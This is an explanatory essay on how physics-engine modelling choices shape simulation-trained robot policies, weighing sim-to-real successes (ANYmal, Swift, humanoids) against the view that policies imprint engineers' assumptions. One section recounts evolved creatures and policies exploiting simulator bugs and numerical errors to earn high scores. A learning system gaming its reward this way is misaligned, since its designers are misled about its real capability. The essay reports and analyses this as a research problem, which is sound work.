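# Physics engines and the human modeling choices they pass on to simulation-trained robots

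## What a physics engine computes and what its makers choose

A physics engine, or simulator, is a program that computes, step by step, how simulated bodies move under forces and contacts. Roboticists use these engines to train robots before using them in the real world. A simulated robot can fall over without breaking, and a graphics processor can run thousands of copies in parallel, faster than real time. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) credit this method with producing four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and drones that beat human champions in races.

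What the robot acquires in training is a policy: a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The policy reads the simulated sensors and issues a command. The engine then advances the simulated world by one time step, often 1 to 5 milliseconds, and usually takes several such steps before the next command. A reward function, which a person writes, turns the result into a number, for instance by adding points for forward speed and subtracting them for a fall. A learning algorithm adjusts the network so that commands with better consequences become more likely, and the loop begins again. The quantity it tries to raise is the expected discounted return,

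J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over many runs, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, a comparison of the equations inside the main engines, put the amount of practice at days or years of simulated time, which means billions of calls to a simulator. Until someone loads the policy onto a real machine, those calls are the only physics it has met.

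If a physics engine reflects its makers' judgments about friction, motors and floors, then training a robot in it involves human input, and the robot may be reliable only where those judgments hold. People still often describe this kind of training as learning without human data, because nobody has to demonstrate the movement.

### One time step

MuJoCo, an engine that Google DeepMind maintains, has unusually full documentation and makes a good specimen. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of the manual on the mathematics, divides a single step into 26 stages. Most of them serve one equation:

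M dv/dt + c = τ + Jᵀf

The symbols have the following meanings.

- v is the list of joint velocities, one for each independent way the robot can move, and dv/dt is the list of accelerations that the engine has to find.
- M is the inertia matrix, which gives the resistance of the joints to acceleration. It depends on the joint positions q, since an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one.
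- c collects gravity and the Coriolis and centrifugal forces that arise when linked bodies rotate.
- τ is the applied force: motor torques, springs and dampers in the joints, drag from air or water, and any outside push.
- f is the list of constraint forces, chiefly the forces at points of contact.
- J, the constraint Jacobian, converts joint velocities into velocities at the contact points. Its transpose Jᵀ works in the other direction and converts contact forces into joint torques.

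Free motion is easy to compute. The engine computes where every body is from the joint positions, and it assembles M, c and τ from the positions and velocities together. If the robot touches nothing and no joint is at its limit, f is zero. Since M is always invertible, the acceleration is then M⁻¹(τ − c).

Next the engine compares the shapes of nearby bodies to find where they touch, and produces a list of contact points. MuJoCo does this before it computes the free acceleration, but the order makes no difference because collision detection uses only positions. The shapes are usually simpler than those of the real objects. MuJoCo, for example, leaves the user to split a hollow or notched object into convex pieces, and its general-purpose routines can represent the contact between two flat faces by a handful of points.

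Every contact point adds rows to J and unknowns to f. Using the contact model the engine's makers chose, a solver then searches for contact forces that stay within the limits of friction and keep the bodies from sinking into one another. MuJoCo's developers call this the hard part of the computation. Once f is known, the acceleration is M⁻¹(τ + Jᵀf − c).

Last comes integration, which turns the acceleration into a new velocity and position. The standard scheme in physics simulation, semi-implicit Euler, uses a time step of length h as follows:

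v_new = v + h · dv/dt

q_new = q + h · v_new

A simple example is a 1-kilogram foot falling straight down with no motor attached. It has one velocity, M is 1 kilogram, and c is its weight, 9.8 newtons. In the air, a 2-millisecond step adds about 0.02 metres per second to its speed. Suppose it reaches the floor at 0.5 metres per second in an engine that treats foot and floor as perfectly hard and allows no bounce. The contact force has to stop the foot within a single step, which takes about 260 newtons with a 2-millisecond step and about 510 with a 1-millisecond step. The foot's path is nearly the same in both cases, but someone's choice of the shorter step roughly doubles the peak force. A policy that reads a force sensor in the foot would train on that force. An engine with soft contacts would typically spread the stop over several steps, with a lower peak.

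### Settled mechanics and four kinds of choice

The mechanics of a freely moving robot are undisputed. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the algorithms for rigid bodies as established, and fast enough to compute the free acceleration of a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom in a few microseconds. But each time a foot makes or breaks contact with the ground, the system switches abruptly from one set of dynamics to another, and engines approximate the switch. MuJoCo's developers regard their own contact equations and the rival family as different approximations to physical reality, each with its strengths.

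The theory of rigid bodies is about as secure as anything in engineering, but it applies only to bodies that do not bend. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real links flex and vibrate under load and that real joints have backlash, the small play between gear teeth. Treating a particular robot as rigid is therefore a modelling choice.

That decision belongs with the choices about the form of the equations, which cover what to include and which law to use for it. Most engines, for example, leave out the battery. A motor's torque depends on the voltage it receives, and the voltage sags when several joints accelerate together, so a real robot may lack the torque for a fast movement that the simulated one performed without trouble. Aljalbout and colleagues attribute the omission to the difficulty of modeling a battery, whose voltage depends on its temperature, age and recent use. Motors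 also need a model, and a common one instantly delivers whatever torque the policy commands.

Parameter values are a different kind of choice. An equation for friction needs a friction coefficient, and an equation for a falling leg needs the leg's mass. An engineer can weigh the leg, but the friction between a rubber foot and a floor the robot hasn't walked on yet is harder to determine, and some properties change as parts wear. When nobody has measured a value, the simulation uses a default. PhysX, the engine in most of NVIDIA's robotics software, by default suppresses any bounce when two bodies meet at less than about 0.5 metres per second, according to Isaac Lab's *Solver Comparison*, a guide for users who move a task from one solver to another. Isaac Lab's MuJoCo-derived solver has no such threshold. A foot that lands on flat ground without bouncing in PhysX may therefore bounce repeatedly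 in the other solver until someone lowers its restitution, the parameter for bounciness. The threshold is part of the equations, while its value is a parameter, and an engineer can easily train a robot without knowing about either.

The numerical method can change the motion even when the equations and parameters stay fixed. MuJoCo's developers call the time step perhaps the most important parameter a user can adjust. A step that is too long makes the simulation unstable, and one that is too short wastes computing time. The choice of integrator also affects the result. In the developers' model of a complicated pendulum that should conserve energy, the motion quickly diverges under two of the engine's integrators and loses energy under another. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the forces four times per step, conserves energy well. With strong damping, however, some integrators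 that need less computation are much more stable than Runge–Kutta. As a default, the developers recommend one of the integrators that need less computation.

Finally, engineers choose the range of conditions to train on. Instead of setting one friction coefficient, an engineer can specify an interval and give each simulated robot a value drawn at random from it, a practice known as domain randomization. The engineer still has to choose an interval that contains the correct value, but doesn't need to know exactly what that value is.

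Different people mostly make these choices. A small group of developers fixes the form of the equations, and everyone who uses the engine inherits them, often without reading them. The training team sets the parameters and the time step, or keeps the defaults, and also sets the ranges. The team can correct a wrong friction coefficient in a minute, but may have to change engines to correct a wrong friction law.

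### The engines and their purposes

The Open Dynamics Engine (ODE) was one of the first open-source simulators to greatly influence robotics, and Bullet followed it. Both originally gave every body its own free position and orientation and used constraint forces to hold the joints together, as video-game engines do. For a robot with many joints, this method produces a large system of equations, and MuJoCo's developers consider it slower and less accurate than describing the robot by its joint angles, as MuJoCo does. Bullet later made joint angles its default too, though Le Lidec and colleagues found that people used Bullet mostly for graphics.

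MuJoCo came from research on control. Its developers wanted an engine that could run inside an optimization program, which repeatedly tries a movement and improves it slightly. For that use, they write, "there is no such thing as fast-enough simulation". They also wanted equations that an optimizer could work with easily. Both goals shaped the contact model, whose first version Emanuel Todorov published in 2011 in a paper on trajectory optimization. The developers argue that the result is also more realistic for soft materials, but realism was never their only requirement. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training described above, later adopted the engine in large numbers.

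PhysX began in video games, and NVIDIA acquired it in 2008. Its role in robotics grew with Isaac Gym, which ran the whole training loop on graphics processors. Le Lidec and colleagues class Isaac Gym among the simulators that use elementary contact models and are built mainly to run many simulations at once. Its successor, Isaac Lab, uses PhysX for physics and includes photorealistic rendering, ready-made motor models and tools for randomization (Mittal, Guo and colleagues, *Isaac Lab*, 2025).

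Two other engines, RaiSim and Drake, were designed for robotics from the start. RaiSim was among the first simulators to produce policies that worked on real four-legged robots. Its code is closed, so Le Lidec and colleagues had to write their own version of its contact solver to study it. Drake has given promising results on difficult manipulation tasks.

Newton, the newest of the group, is an open-source engine that NVIDIA is developing with Google DeepMind and Disney Research, according to NVIDIA's *Announcing Newton, an Open Source Physics Engine for Robotics Simulation*. It has several solvers, some of them for cloth and soft bodies. Its main solver for rigid robots is MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind wrote for parallel simulation on NVIDIA hardware. A team that chooses Newton for a walking robot will therefore normally get MuJoCo's approach to contact.

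PhysX, MuJoCo and Newton are all under active development in late 2026, and NVIDIA's Isaac Lab framework now brings them together. Version 3.0, which supports both PhysX and Newton, became generally available on 21 October 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出*, 2026). *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an NVIDIA post for that November's Conference on Robot Learning, reports that version 3.0 with Newton has up to 2.5 times the training throughput of version 2.3 with PhysX on a benchmark of dexterous manipulation with vision. This figure measures speed, not accuracy, and it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the engine, because the framework changed too. PhysX is still the default in Isaac Sim 6.2, the simulation application underneath Isaac Lab, according to NVIDIA's *Release notes* from the autumn.

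These defaults affect robots already in use. Agility Robotics trains its humanoid Digit in Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab and has deployed it with the logistics company GXO and the manufacturer Schaeffler, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026). Isaac Lab's developers warn that a task usually needs retuning after a change of engine, because contact and friction behave differently between solvers.

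### The reality gap and the performance gap

Roboticists use "gap" for two different quantities, and Aljalbout and colleagues define them separately. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. It has a part for dynamics and a part for perception. The dynamics part is

G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, a is the action, and T gives the probabilities of the next state, with one version for the simulator and one for the world. D is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. E is the average over states and actions from the real environment. The perception part has the same form, with sensor readings in place of next states.

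The performance gap belongs to one policy. It is the difference between the return that the policy earns in simulation and the return that it earns on the real robot:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

A small performance gap between simulation and reality has to be judged together with the return on the real robot, because a policy that falls over immediately in both has a gap of zero.

Aljalbout and colleagues stress that nobody can close the reality gap completely or needs to, because a policy can tolerate differences between simulation and the real world. Suppose the simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8 and the real floor 0.5. Under the usual law of friction, a foot slips once its sideways force exceeds the coefficient times the force pressing it down. A policy that walks with short steps and never pushes sideways with more than 0.4 of the downward force will keep its footing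 on both floors. A policy that corners hard and uses 0.7 will run well in simulation but slip on the real floor. Measurements of the reality gap can miss the same error. If an engineer records data only from the cautious walk, the simulated and real feet both stick at every step, so the data won't show that the friction coefficient is wrong.

Training can also favour a policy that would slip on a real floor. Cornering hard is faster, so it earns more reward on a simulated floor with too much grip, and the learning algorithm can't distinguish reward due to accurate physics from reward due to a mistaken friction coefficient. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can reach excellent scores in simulation by exploiting the engine's modelling errors and corner cases.

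## The case that simulator-trained skill is skill at physics

Policies trained in simulation often work on a real robot at the first attempt, with no further training, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer. This would be surprising if the policies had mostly learned to exploit modelling errors. The case for calling the result skill at physics is that the simulated and real worlds share the mechanical structure that matters for the task, and a policy with sensors corrects small modelling errors as it moves. On this view, a policy that works on hardware it never trained on must have learned something true of both worlds.

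### Shared structure and feedback

A real robot and its simulated copy follow the same equation of motion, with somewhat different numbers. Gravity is equally strong in both worlds. In both, a robot in mid-air can't change the path of its centre of mass by moving its legs, and a foot slips if it pushes sideways too hard.

These facts settle much of what a robot has to do. Suppose someone shoves a walking robot, which must then step forward to avoid a fall. In the simplest model of balance, a point mass stays at a constant height z above the ground on a leg that weighs nothing. If the mass is moving at speed v, it will come to rest above the foot when the foot lands ahead of it by a distance

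d = v √(z/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a centre of mass 0.7 metres up and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, d is about 13 centimetres. The robot's weight doesn't appear in the formula. Neither does the friction coefficient, as long as the foot doesn't slip, and neither does the softness of the engine's contacts. Any engine with the right gravity and leg lengths would favour a step of about this length, and the same step would save a real robot.

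Where the numbers do differ, feedback makes up part of the difference. Suppose a robot should walk at 1 metre per second. In simulation its speed v equals the command u, but the real robot has weaker motors and reaches only 0.8u. A policy that always issued u = 1 would walk 20 percent too slowly. A policy that adds nine times the measured shortfall issues

u = 1 + 9(1 − v)

and the real robot settles at about 0.98 metres per second, an error of roughly 2 percent. Nobody had to measure the motors. Feedback has limits, though. If sensor readings arrive late, a correction this strong can make the robot oscillate, and no correction helps a motor that is already at its maximum torque.

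A policy that relied on something only the engine had, such as a floor with impossible grip, would fail on the real robot, so one that succeeds there must rely mainly on features the simulation shares with the real world. On this view, transfer is therefore evidence of what the policy learned.

None of this requires closing the reality gap, and Aljalbout and colleagues question whether accurate physics is the right target. In research they review, a learned model of the dynamics gave better control when it was most accurate near high-reward movements than when it was equally accurate everywhere. Errors about states the robot never visits don't affect its control. Another group tuned a controller that plans ahead with a simulator, and it worked better with physical parameters chosen to give the best control than with the most likely ones.

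### A blind quadruped and a racing drone

Much of the early evidence came from ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to make it walk blind, using joint sensors and an inertial unit but no camera or laser scanner. They first trained a teacher policy with information that only a simulator can supply, including the shape of the ground around each foot, the contact forces and the friction coefficient. A student policy then learned to reproduce the teacher's actions and its internal summary of the terrain from a history of ordinary sensor readings, so it learned to infer what the ground was like from the recent motion of the legs. *SleepWalking* (2026), a paper on blind walking, counts this among the results that established that such histories can support robust walking on terrain the robot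 can't see.

The policy trained only on rigid simulated ground, yet it controlled real ANYmals through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water, with no tuning between places. On moss the robot averaged 0.45 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for an earlier hand-designed controller. The policy also controlled two robots without failure through four 60-minute missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots search underground spaces and nobody may touch them.

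In one indoor test, the team loaded the robot with 10 kilograms, 22.7 percent of its weight, though the simulation had never included such a load. The robot still climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres. With the older controller, it climbed none. In another test, a front foot caught on a step 16.8 centimetres high, above the roughly 13 centimetres the front feet clear in normal walking. On its next swing the robot lifted the foot higher and got over. Nobody had programmed this reflex, and the robot also coped when an obstacle struck its shin instead of its foot.

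Lee and colleagues concluded that simulating the full variety of the physical world may be unnecessary. But their simulation included a motor model learned from data, and the robot had only one gait, a fairly cautious trot.

Drone racing leaves much less room for caution. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, which raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. Besides flying better, Swift had the advantage of a shorter delay between sensing and acting, 40 milliseconds against an average of 220 for expert pilots.

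The policy trained for 100 million steps in a simulation of that particular drone, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The simulation was based on rigid-body mechanics, with each propeller's lift proportional to the square of its speed and polynomials for the other aerodynamic forces. The team also modelled the battery, which most engines leave out. They did not randomize the drone's dynamics, but they did fit parts of the simulation to real flights, which critics can use against the argument.

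### Hands, arms and humanoids since 2025

Transfer has since become quicker and more routine. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) present a free training framework built on MJX, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. In less than eight weeks, they put policies on six robots: a four-legged Unitree Go1, three humanoids, a robot hand and a robot arm. The Go1 walked on grass and concrete, stood on its front or hind legs, and got up after falls. The humanoids walked and turned on indoor floors.

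The arm pushed a foam block to within 3 centimetres and 10 degrees of a target pose in 85.7 percent of 35 trials. In a simpler task, with its movement restricted to a plane, it used camera images to pick up a small block and succeeded in all 12 trials. The hand had to turn a cube repeatedly to new orientations without dropping it. Over ten trials, it made a median of 3.5 successful turns before failing, with a best of 27 and a worst of 1.

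Much recent work on humanoids concerns motion tracking, in which the robot reproduces a recorded human movement while keeping its balance. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained one policy in Isaac Lab on 700 hours of human motion and ran it on the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.3 metres tall. The simulated robot completed all 124 of the varied motions they tried, and the real one completed 123. The average error in the position of its body parts rose only from 22.3 millimetres in simulation to 25.7 on the real robot. *Humanoid-GPT* (2026) likewise reports accuracy on the real robot close to that in simulation, on four dances absent from training.

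Training SONIC took seven days on 128 graphics processors. SONIC is no longer the leading result. In November 2026, 钛媒体's *单卡3小时干翻128张卡7天* reported that SuperMimic, a system from Berkeley, had beaten the best result from a run of that size after three hours on one processor.

Testing a policy in a second engine is another check, since a policy that relied on one engine's quirks should do badly in another. *SONIC-K1* (2026), which adapts SONIC to a smaller humanoid, reports that its policy stayed upright on 98.7 percent of motions in Isaac Lab and 98.4 percent in MuJoCo. However, two engines can share an error, and the team followed this release with another round of training for the real robot.

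Parkour is a harder test because the robot must strike obstacles with its hands and feet at speed. In *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a G1 climb a 1.25-metre wall, 96 percent of its own height, in 3.63 seconds. The robot also ran a 60-second obstacle course, choosing its own moves from depth images. On another run, it adjusted when people shifted obstacles by about half a metre. *HC2Robot* (2026) reports success rates, which such demonstrations usually lack. In 20 trials per setting, a G1 crossed stairs, 40-centimetre gaps and slopes every time, and 40-centimetre platforms 19 times. On courses that mixed stairs, gaps and slopes in arrangements absent from training, it succeeded 20, 19 and 17 times as the difficulty rose.

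Handling objects while walking remains less reliable. *Zero-HLM* (2026), which trains humanoids for such tasks entirely in simulation, reports that real-world success rose from 23 to 69 percent across five settings that differed from the original tasks.

### Objections and replies

All these results come from teams that wanted transfer to work, and teams have little reason to publish failures. Published work may also show only the best runs. *Movens-Zero* (2026) presents 30 clips of a G1 and says that they illustrate the range of its behaviour and do not estimate a success rate. Wu and colleagues give success rates only for simulation. Company announcements are even harder to evaluate. One example is Skild AI's account of real-world soccer after more than 140 years of simulated self-play, covered in Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026).

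Defenders can point to cases that left little room to select favorable results. Outsiders ran the DARPA contest, and Lee and colleagues report no failures in any of their missions there. Kaufmann and colleagues report Swift's ten losses along with its wins. Swift collided with its opponent in four of the losses, collided with a gate in four, and was slower in two. Fixed sets of trials also limit selection, although 20 trials is a small set. A robot that failed 14 percent of the time would still succeed in all 20 trials about once in every 20 such tests.

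Selection also can't account for the wall climb. The G1 has 29 joints to coordinate, and no lucky sequence of commands would get it up a wall nearly as tall as itself. One genuine video shows that the real robot can make the climb, but not how often it succeeds.

Another objection is that engineers adjust the simulator until transfer works. Aljalbout and colleagues include this in their general recipe, in which engineers test the policy on the real robot, adjust the simulation's parameters based on the result, and retrain. *PROOF* (2026), for example, trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to leap gaps and climb platforms. The robot's stated maximum joint torque is 45 newton-metres, but a simulation with that limit transferred badly to aggressive movements. Lowering the limit to 30 improved transfer substantially.

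Engineers can also adjust the training data. *LIMMT* (2026) credits its transfer partly to a filter that removes human motions likely to widen the gap between simulation and reality. Changes like these give the hardware an indirect part in training, because engineers make them in response to its successes and failures.

Defenders reply that such adjustments carry very little information. A torque limit is a single number and contains nothing about how to leap a gap. Physicists also estimate constants from experiments, and nobody concludes that their theories merely reflect the fitting. The lower limit may even be closer to the truth, since a motor delivers less torque when the battery voltage sags. But it may instead compensate for an unrelated error, such as an unmodelled delay, and better transfer alone can't show which explanation is right. Such compensation is a real possibility, because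 in the research on controllers that Aljalbout and colleagues review, the parameters that gave the best control were not the most likely ones. Tests in conditions for which nobody adjusted anything are therefore stronger evidence, and ANYmal's unsimulated load and its walks through mud are among the best available.

Correcting Swift's simulation took more than a single number. The team first flew the real drone for about 50 seconds under a simulation-trained policy, with a motion-capture system supplying its exact position. They recorded how the drone's acceleration differed from the simulated values and how far its own position estimates drifted. They then added both discrepancies to the simulation and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

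To find out how much this mattered, Kaufmann and colleagues compared their policy in simulation with three alternatives: a policy trained under idealized dynamics, a policy trained with domain randomization, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All three alternatives completed the course under ideal conditions, but none finished a lap with more realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates. Their failure is serious evidence against the simple version of the argument, because they modeled gravity and inertia correctly and used feedback. Shared structure and feedback may not be enough at the limits of a machine's performance.

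Defenders can still say the corrections were small. The correction to the dynamics used 800 to 1,000 samples, against 100 million steps of simulated practice, and a second round of corrections changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds. Kaufmann and colleagues compare the correction to the week the human champions had to practise on the same track, and nobody thinks less of the champions' skill for that practice. Part of the correction concerned the camera-based position estimates rather than forces. Given exact positions, the uncorrected policy flew the real course well enough to collect the data for the corrections.

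That last point is weaker than it looks because the simulation already contained aerodynamic coefficients the team had estimated from flights on the same track. Swift supports the narrower claim that much of its skill came from general mechanics, and that measurements of one drone on one course provided the accuracy racing requires.

Success on a task shows only that the simulator's errors didn't matter for that task. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) describes a G1 robot that kept its balance while squatting with both feet down on a soft mattress, a surface it hadn't trained on. According to the paper, stable walking on the mattress would probably need dedicated training. The squats alone therefore don't show that the policy can cope with soft ground in general.

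The natural reply is to point to the range of things a single policy can do. A simulation error that is harmless in a squat may matter in a jump or a turn, so each new kind of movement that the same policy performs on a real robot rules out more of the errors that matter. One ANYmal policy coped with many kinds of ground that nobody had simulated, and one SONIC policy performed 123 different motions.

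SONIC's remaining errors, however, differ between the upper body and the feet. The average position error in the upper body was 21.8 millimetres in simulation and 22.2 on the real robot, but at the feet it rose from 29.0 to 53.7 millimetres. The arms mostly move through air, where the mechanics are undisputed, while the feet depend on how the engine models contact. Luo and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the difficulty of placing feet precisely under real contact conditions. The robot hand's short runs with the cube partly fit the same pattern. Zakka and colleagues suggest that more accurate collision shapes would help, but so would better camera coverage, and some failures came from flexing in the inexpensive hand itself.

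## The case that it is an imprint of engineers' assumptions

A learning algorithm increases the return that the physics engine computes. Where the engine is wrong, the algorithm increases the wrong quantity, and nothing in training corrects the error. People who see simulator-trained skill as an imprint of engineers' assumptions base their argument on this. They accept that policies transfer to real robots, but they argue that a policy fits the engine it trained in, including the parts that people simplified or got wrong, even if a particular task doesn't depend on those parts.

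### How training selects for errors

Suppose the simulated return of a policy π is its real return plus an error:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

The error e(π) is positive when the engine flatters the policy. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest simulated return and π* the policy that would do best on the real robot. Since no policy beats π̂ in simulation,

J_real(π̂) + e(π̂) ≥ J_real(π*) + e(π*)

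Rearranging gives

e(π̂) − e(π*) ≥ J_real(π*) − J_real(π̂) ≥ 0

The engine overestimates the policy that scores best in training at least as much as it overestimates the policy that performs best in reality. The difference between the two overestimates is at least as large as the real performance lost by choosing the first policy over the second. The result needs no assumption about the robot or the kind of error.

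In the earlier example of a simulated floor with too much grip, suppose the return is walking speed. A cautious gait reaches 1.0 metre per second both in simulation and on the real floor, while one that corners hard reaches 1.4 in simulation but only 0.6 on the real floor. Training picks the gait that corners hard because it is faster in simulation. The engine overstates that gait's speed by 0.8 metres per second, and the robot walks 0.4 metres per second slower on the real floor than it would with the cautious gait.

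The same inequality limits the harm from engine error. If the error is equal for every policy, it does not worsen the robot's performance, however large it is. It does so only when it varies between policies and training can reach a policy whose simulated score it inflates.

Even random simulator errors can make the chosen policy look better than it is, and the effect grows with a longer search. If ten policies perform equally well in reality and their simulator errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the one that looks best in simulation will look, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. With a thousand policies, the figure is about 3.2. Real training improves one policy in small steps rather than drawing policies at random, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not its size. Faster engines don't remove the problem, because they allow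 longer searches.

### Creatures that exploited their engines

The best-known cases come from digital evolution, in which a program repeatedly scores candidate designs and makes randomly altered copies of the highest scorers. The score plays the same role as reward in training a policy. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks, along with the small neural networks that drove their joints. He warned that such creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors.

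*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, describes how creatures that Sims selected for swimming twitched small body parts and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims's simulator at first advanced the motion with a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical movements but accumulated errors in fast ones.

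A weight on a spring shows why twitching can pay. The simplest Euler method moves a body using its old velocity, while the semi-implicit version now standard in engines uses the new one. Under the simplest method, every step multiplies the energy of the oscillation by

1 + h²ω²

where h is the time step and ω is 2π times the number of oscillations per second. With a 1-millisecond step, a weight that oscillates once a second gains about 4 percent in energy every second. A weight that oscillates ten times a second multiplies its energy by about 50 in the same time.

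Selecting for jumping exposed an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. In other runs, a fault in the handling of momentum let creatures evolve paddles and travel by hitting themselves with them.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots built from cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated the longest time step at which each body would stay stable. The estimate was based on the assumption that bodies with many cells were less stable, so they got shorter steps. Selection then favoured bodies with only a few cells, which got long steps. During a long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the engine detected a collision. When the engine pushed them out, it added energy that had no physical source, so the creatures vibrated and drifted quickly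 across the ground. If the push grows in proportion to depth, as a spring's does, a cell that sinks ten times deeper gets back a hundred times the energy.

In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator stored forces as numbers of limited size, and a number that was too large rolled over to zero. An enormous braking force therefore counted as no force, which earned a perfect score for a gentle landing. In NERO, a video game with evolving robots, a little-known bug in the Torque game engine let the robots wiggle up vertical walls that their trainers expected them to walk around.

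Some of the surprises in the collection had nothing to do with faulty physics. Sims first scored walking by average ground speed over ten seconds, and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A real tower would also fall, so the mistake was in the score.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of the 90 anecdotes that researchers sent in after a call for submissions, so the collection can't show how often exploits happen. Sims's and Cheney's creatures could also change their own bodies, which gave them more ways to find a fault than a robot with fixed hardware. Blatant faults are probably rarer in current engines, which have had years of heavy use.

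A milder example from 2026 may be *PROOF*, which lowered the torque limit to improve transfer. If the real motors could not deliver the manufacturer's stated torque, the original simulation rewarded leaps that used torque the robot didn't have. Nobody would notice the problem in simulation, because a leap with slightly too much torque looks like a good leap.

### From Brooks to Levine

Researchers made this argument before any of today's engines existed. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, a paper for a Paris conference in December 1991, Rodney Brooks examined what happens when programs evolved in simulation run on a real robot. He warned that without regular tests on real robots, researchers might work hard on problems that never come up in the real world. He also warned that programs that did well in simulation would almost certainly fail on real robots, because real sensing, actuation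 and dynamics are so hard to simulate.

The prediction of near-certain failure has proved largely wrong, because quadrupeds, drones and humanoids have since transferred from simulation to real hardware at the first attempt. The worry that simulation would lead researchers to work on the wrong problems remains more credible, since whoever builds a simulation still decides which problems it contains.

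Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, has developed this worry furthest. In a 2023 interview with the research company Imbue, he described robotics as a history of abstractions that engineers pushed to their limits. Engineers used rigid-body mechanics to get robots into factories, but it is harder to apply in a home, even if every object is rigid, because nobody knows each object's exact shape or mass distribution.

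Levine's essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025) makes this an argument about training data for robotic foundation models, which are large networks meant to handle many tasks. A spork is a poor substitute for both a spoon and a fork. The essay's sporks are simulations, videos of people, recordings from hand-held grippers and other substitutes for real robot data. For each substitute, a person has to design how it corresponds to the robot. In a simulation, the designer decides what objects exist, how they behave and which differences from reality to ignore. The learner can practise only what the design can represent, so the designer's foresight limits what it can learn.

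Readers debating the essay in its comments restate the next step in terms of overlap. Substitute data help where they overlap with real data, meaning that the model can't tell the two apart. As models improve, they get better at telling the two apart, so the overlap shrinks. The designer can restore it by hiding the differences from the model, but this also removes information the model needs to generalize. On this reasoning, substitutes can supplement real data but can't replace them.

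Levine gave a more general version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He said that experience a system creates for itself lets it rehearse and consider what would have happened if it had acted differently, but adds nothing to what it knows about the world. In classical robotics, that knowledge comes from a person who writes differential equations and codes them, which Levine called using simulation "to inject human knowledge".

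The overlap step barely applies to a policy like ANYmal's, because it concerns models that see both simulated and real data and can learn to treat them differently. ANYmal's walking policy trained only in simulation. The point about foresight does apply to ANYmal, but its broadest form is too strong. Nobody designed the robot's reflex of lifting a foot higher after catching it on a step, and nobody thought of swimming by twitching. Lehman and colleagues take such surprises as evidence that digital evolution doesn't blindly reflect its creators' desires and biases. Designers fix the rules and the circumstances, but learners find behaviour within them that the designers never imagined, some of it useful and some of it spurious.

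Rehearsal can also greatly improve skill. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet a program given only the rules can become far stronger than any person by playing against itself. Nobody would describe its skill as an imprint of whoever wrote the rules. But the comparison favours Levine in one respect, because a robot, unlike a chess program, doesn't perform under exactly the rules it practised with.

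Real data also carry human choices. One reader of the essay points out that a model trained on a person operating a robot remotely will solve problems the way that person does. At Google, Levine's team collected real data by having 18 robots practise picking up objects in a room for months. The robots made several hundred thousand attempts, or roughly two years of robot time. The method worked, but Levine told Imbue that later systems that combined deep learning with simulation and 3D information worked better.

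In a more recent interview with Brian Heater (2026), *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, Levine called simulation and video good things to use, and expected them to help more when added to models that already have plenty of real-world data. Levine compared this to a pilot, who gets a lot from an unrealistic flight simulator because the pilot already knows roughly how the real world works. Physical Intelligence has built its business around collecting real-world data, so Levine has a commercial interest in this conclusion as well as long experience of the problem.

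### Success without truth

When a policy transfers successfully, defenders of simulation infer that it learned something true of both worlds. In *Models of success versus the success of models*, the philosopher Eric Winsberg (2006) gives an example from fluid simulation that is a reason to be cautious about this inference. A shock wave in air is thinner than a thousandth of a millimetre, far thinner than the grid cells on which a computer usually calculates the flow. Without correction, the calculation tends to produce false ripples around the shock. Programmers therefore add artificial viscosity, an internal friction much stronger than the fluid's own, which spreads the shock over several cells and removes the ripples.

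Winsberg argues that artificial viscosity is reliable across a wide range of applications but isn't even approximately a true account of fluids. He therefore considers it a counterexample to the principle that success implies truth. Scientific realism, the view that a theory's success is best explained by its being at least roughly true, rests on that principle.

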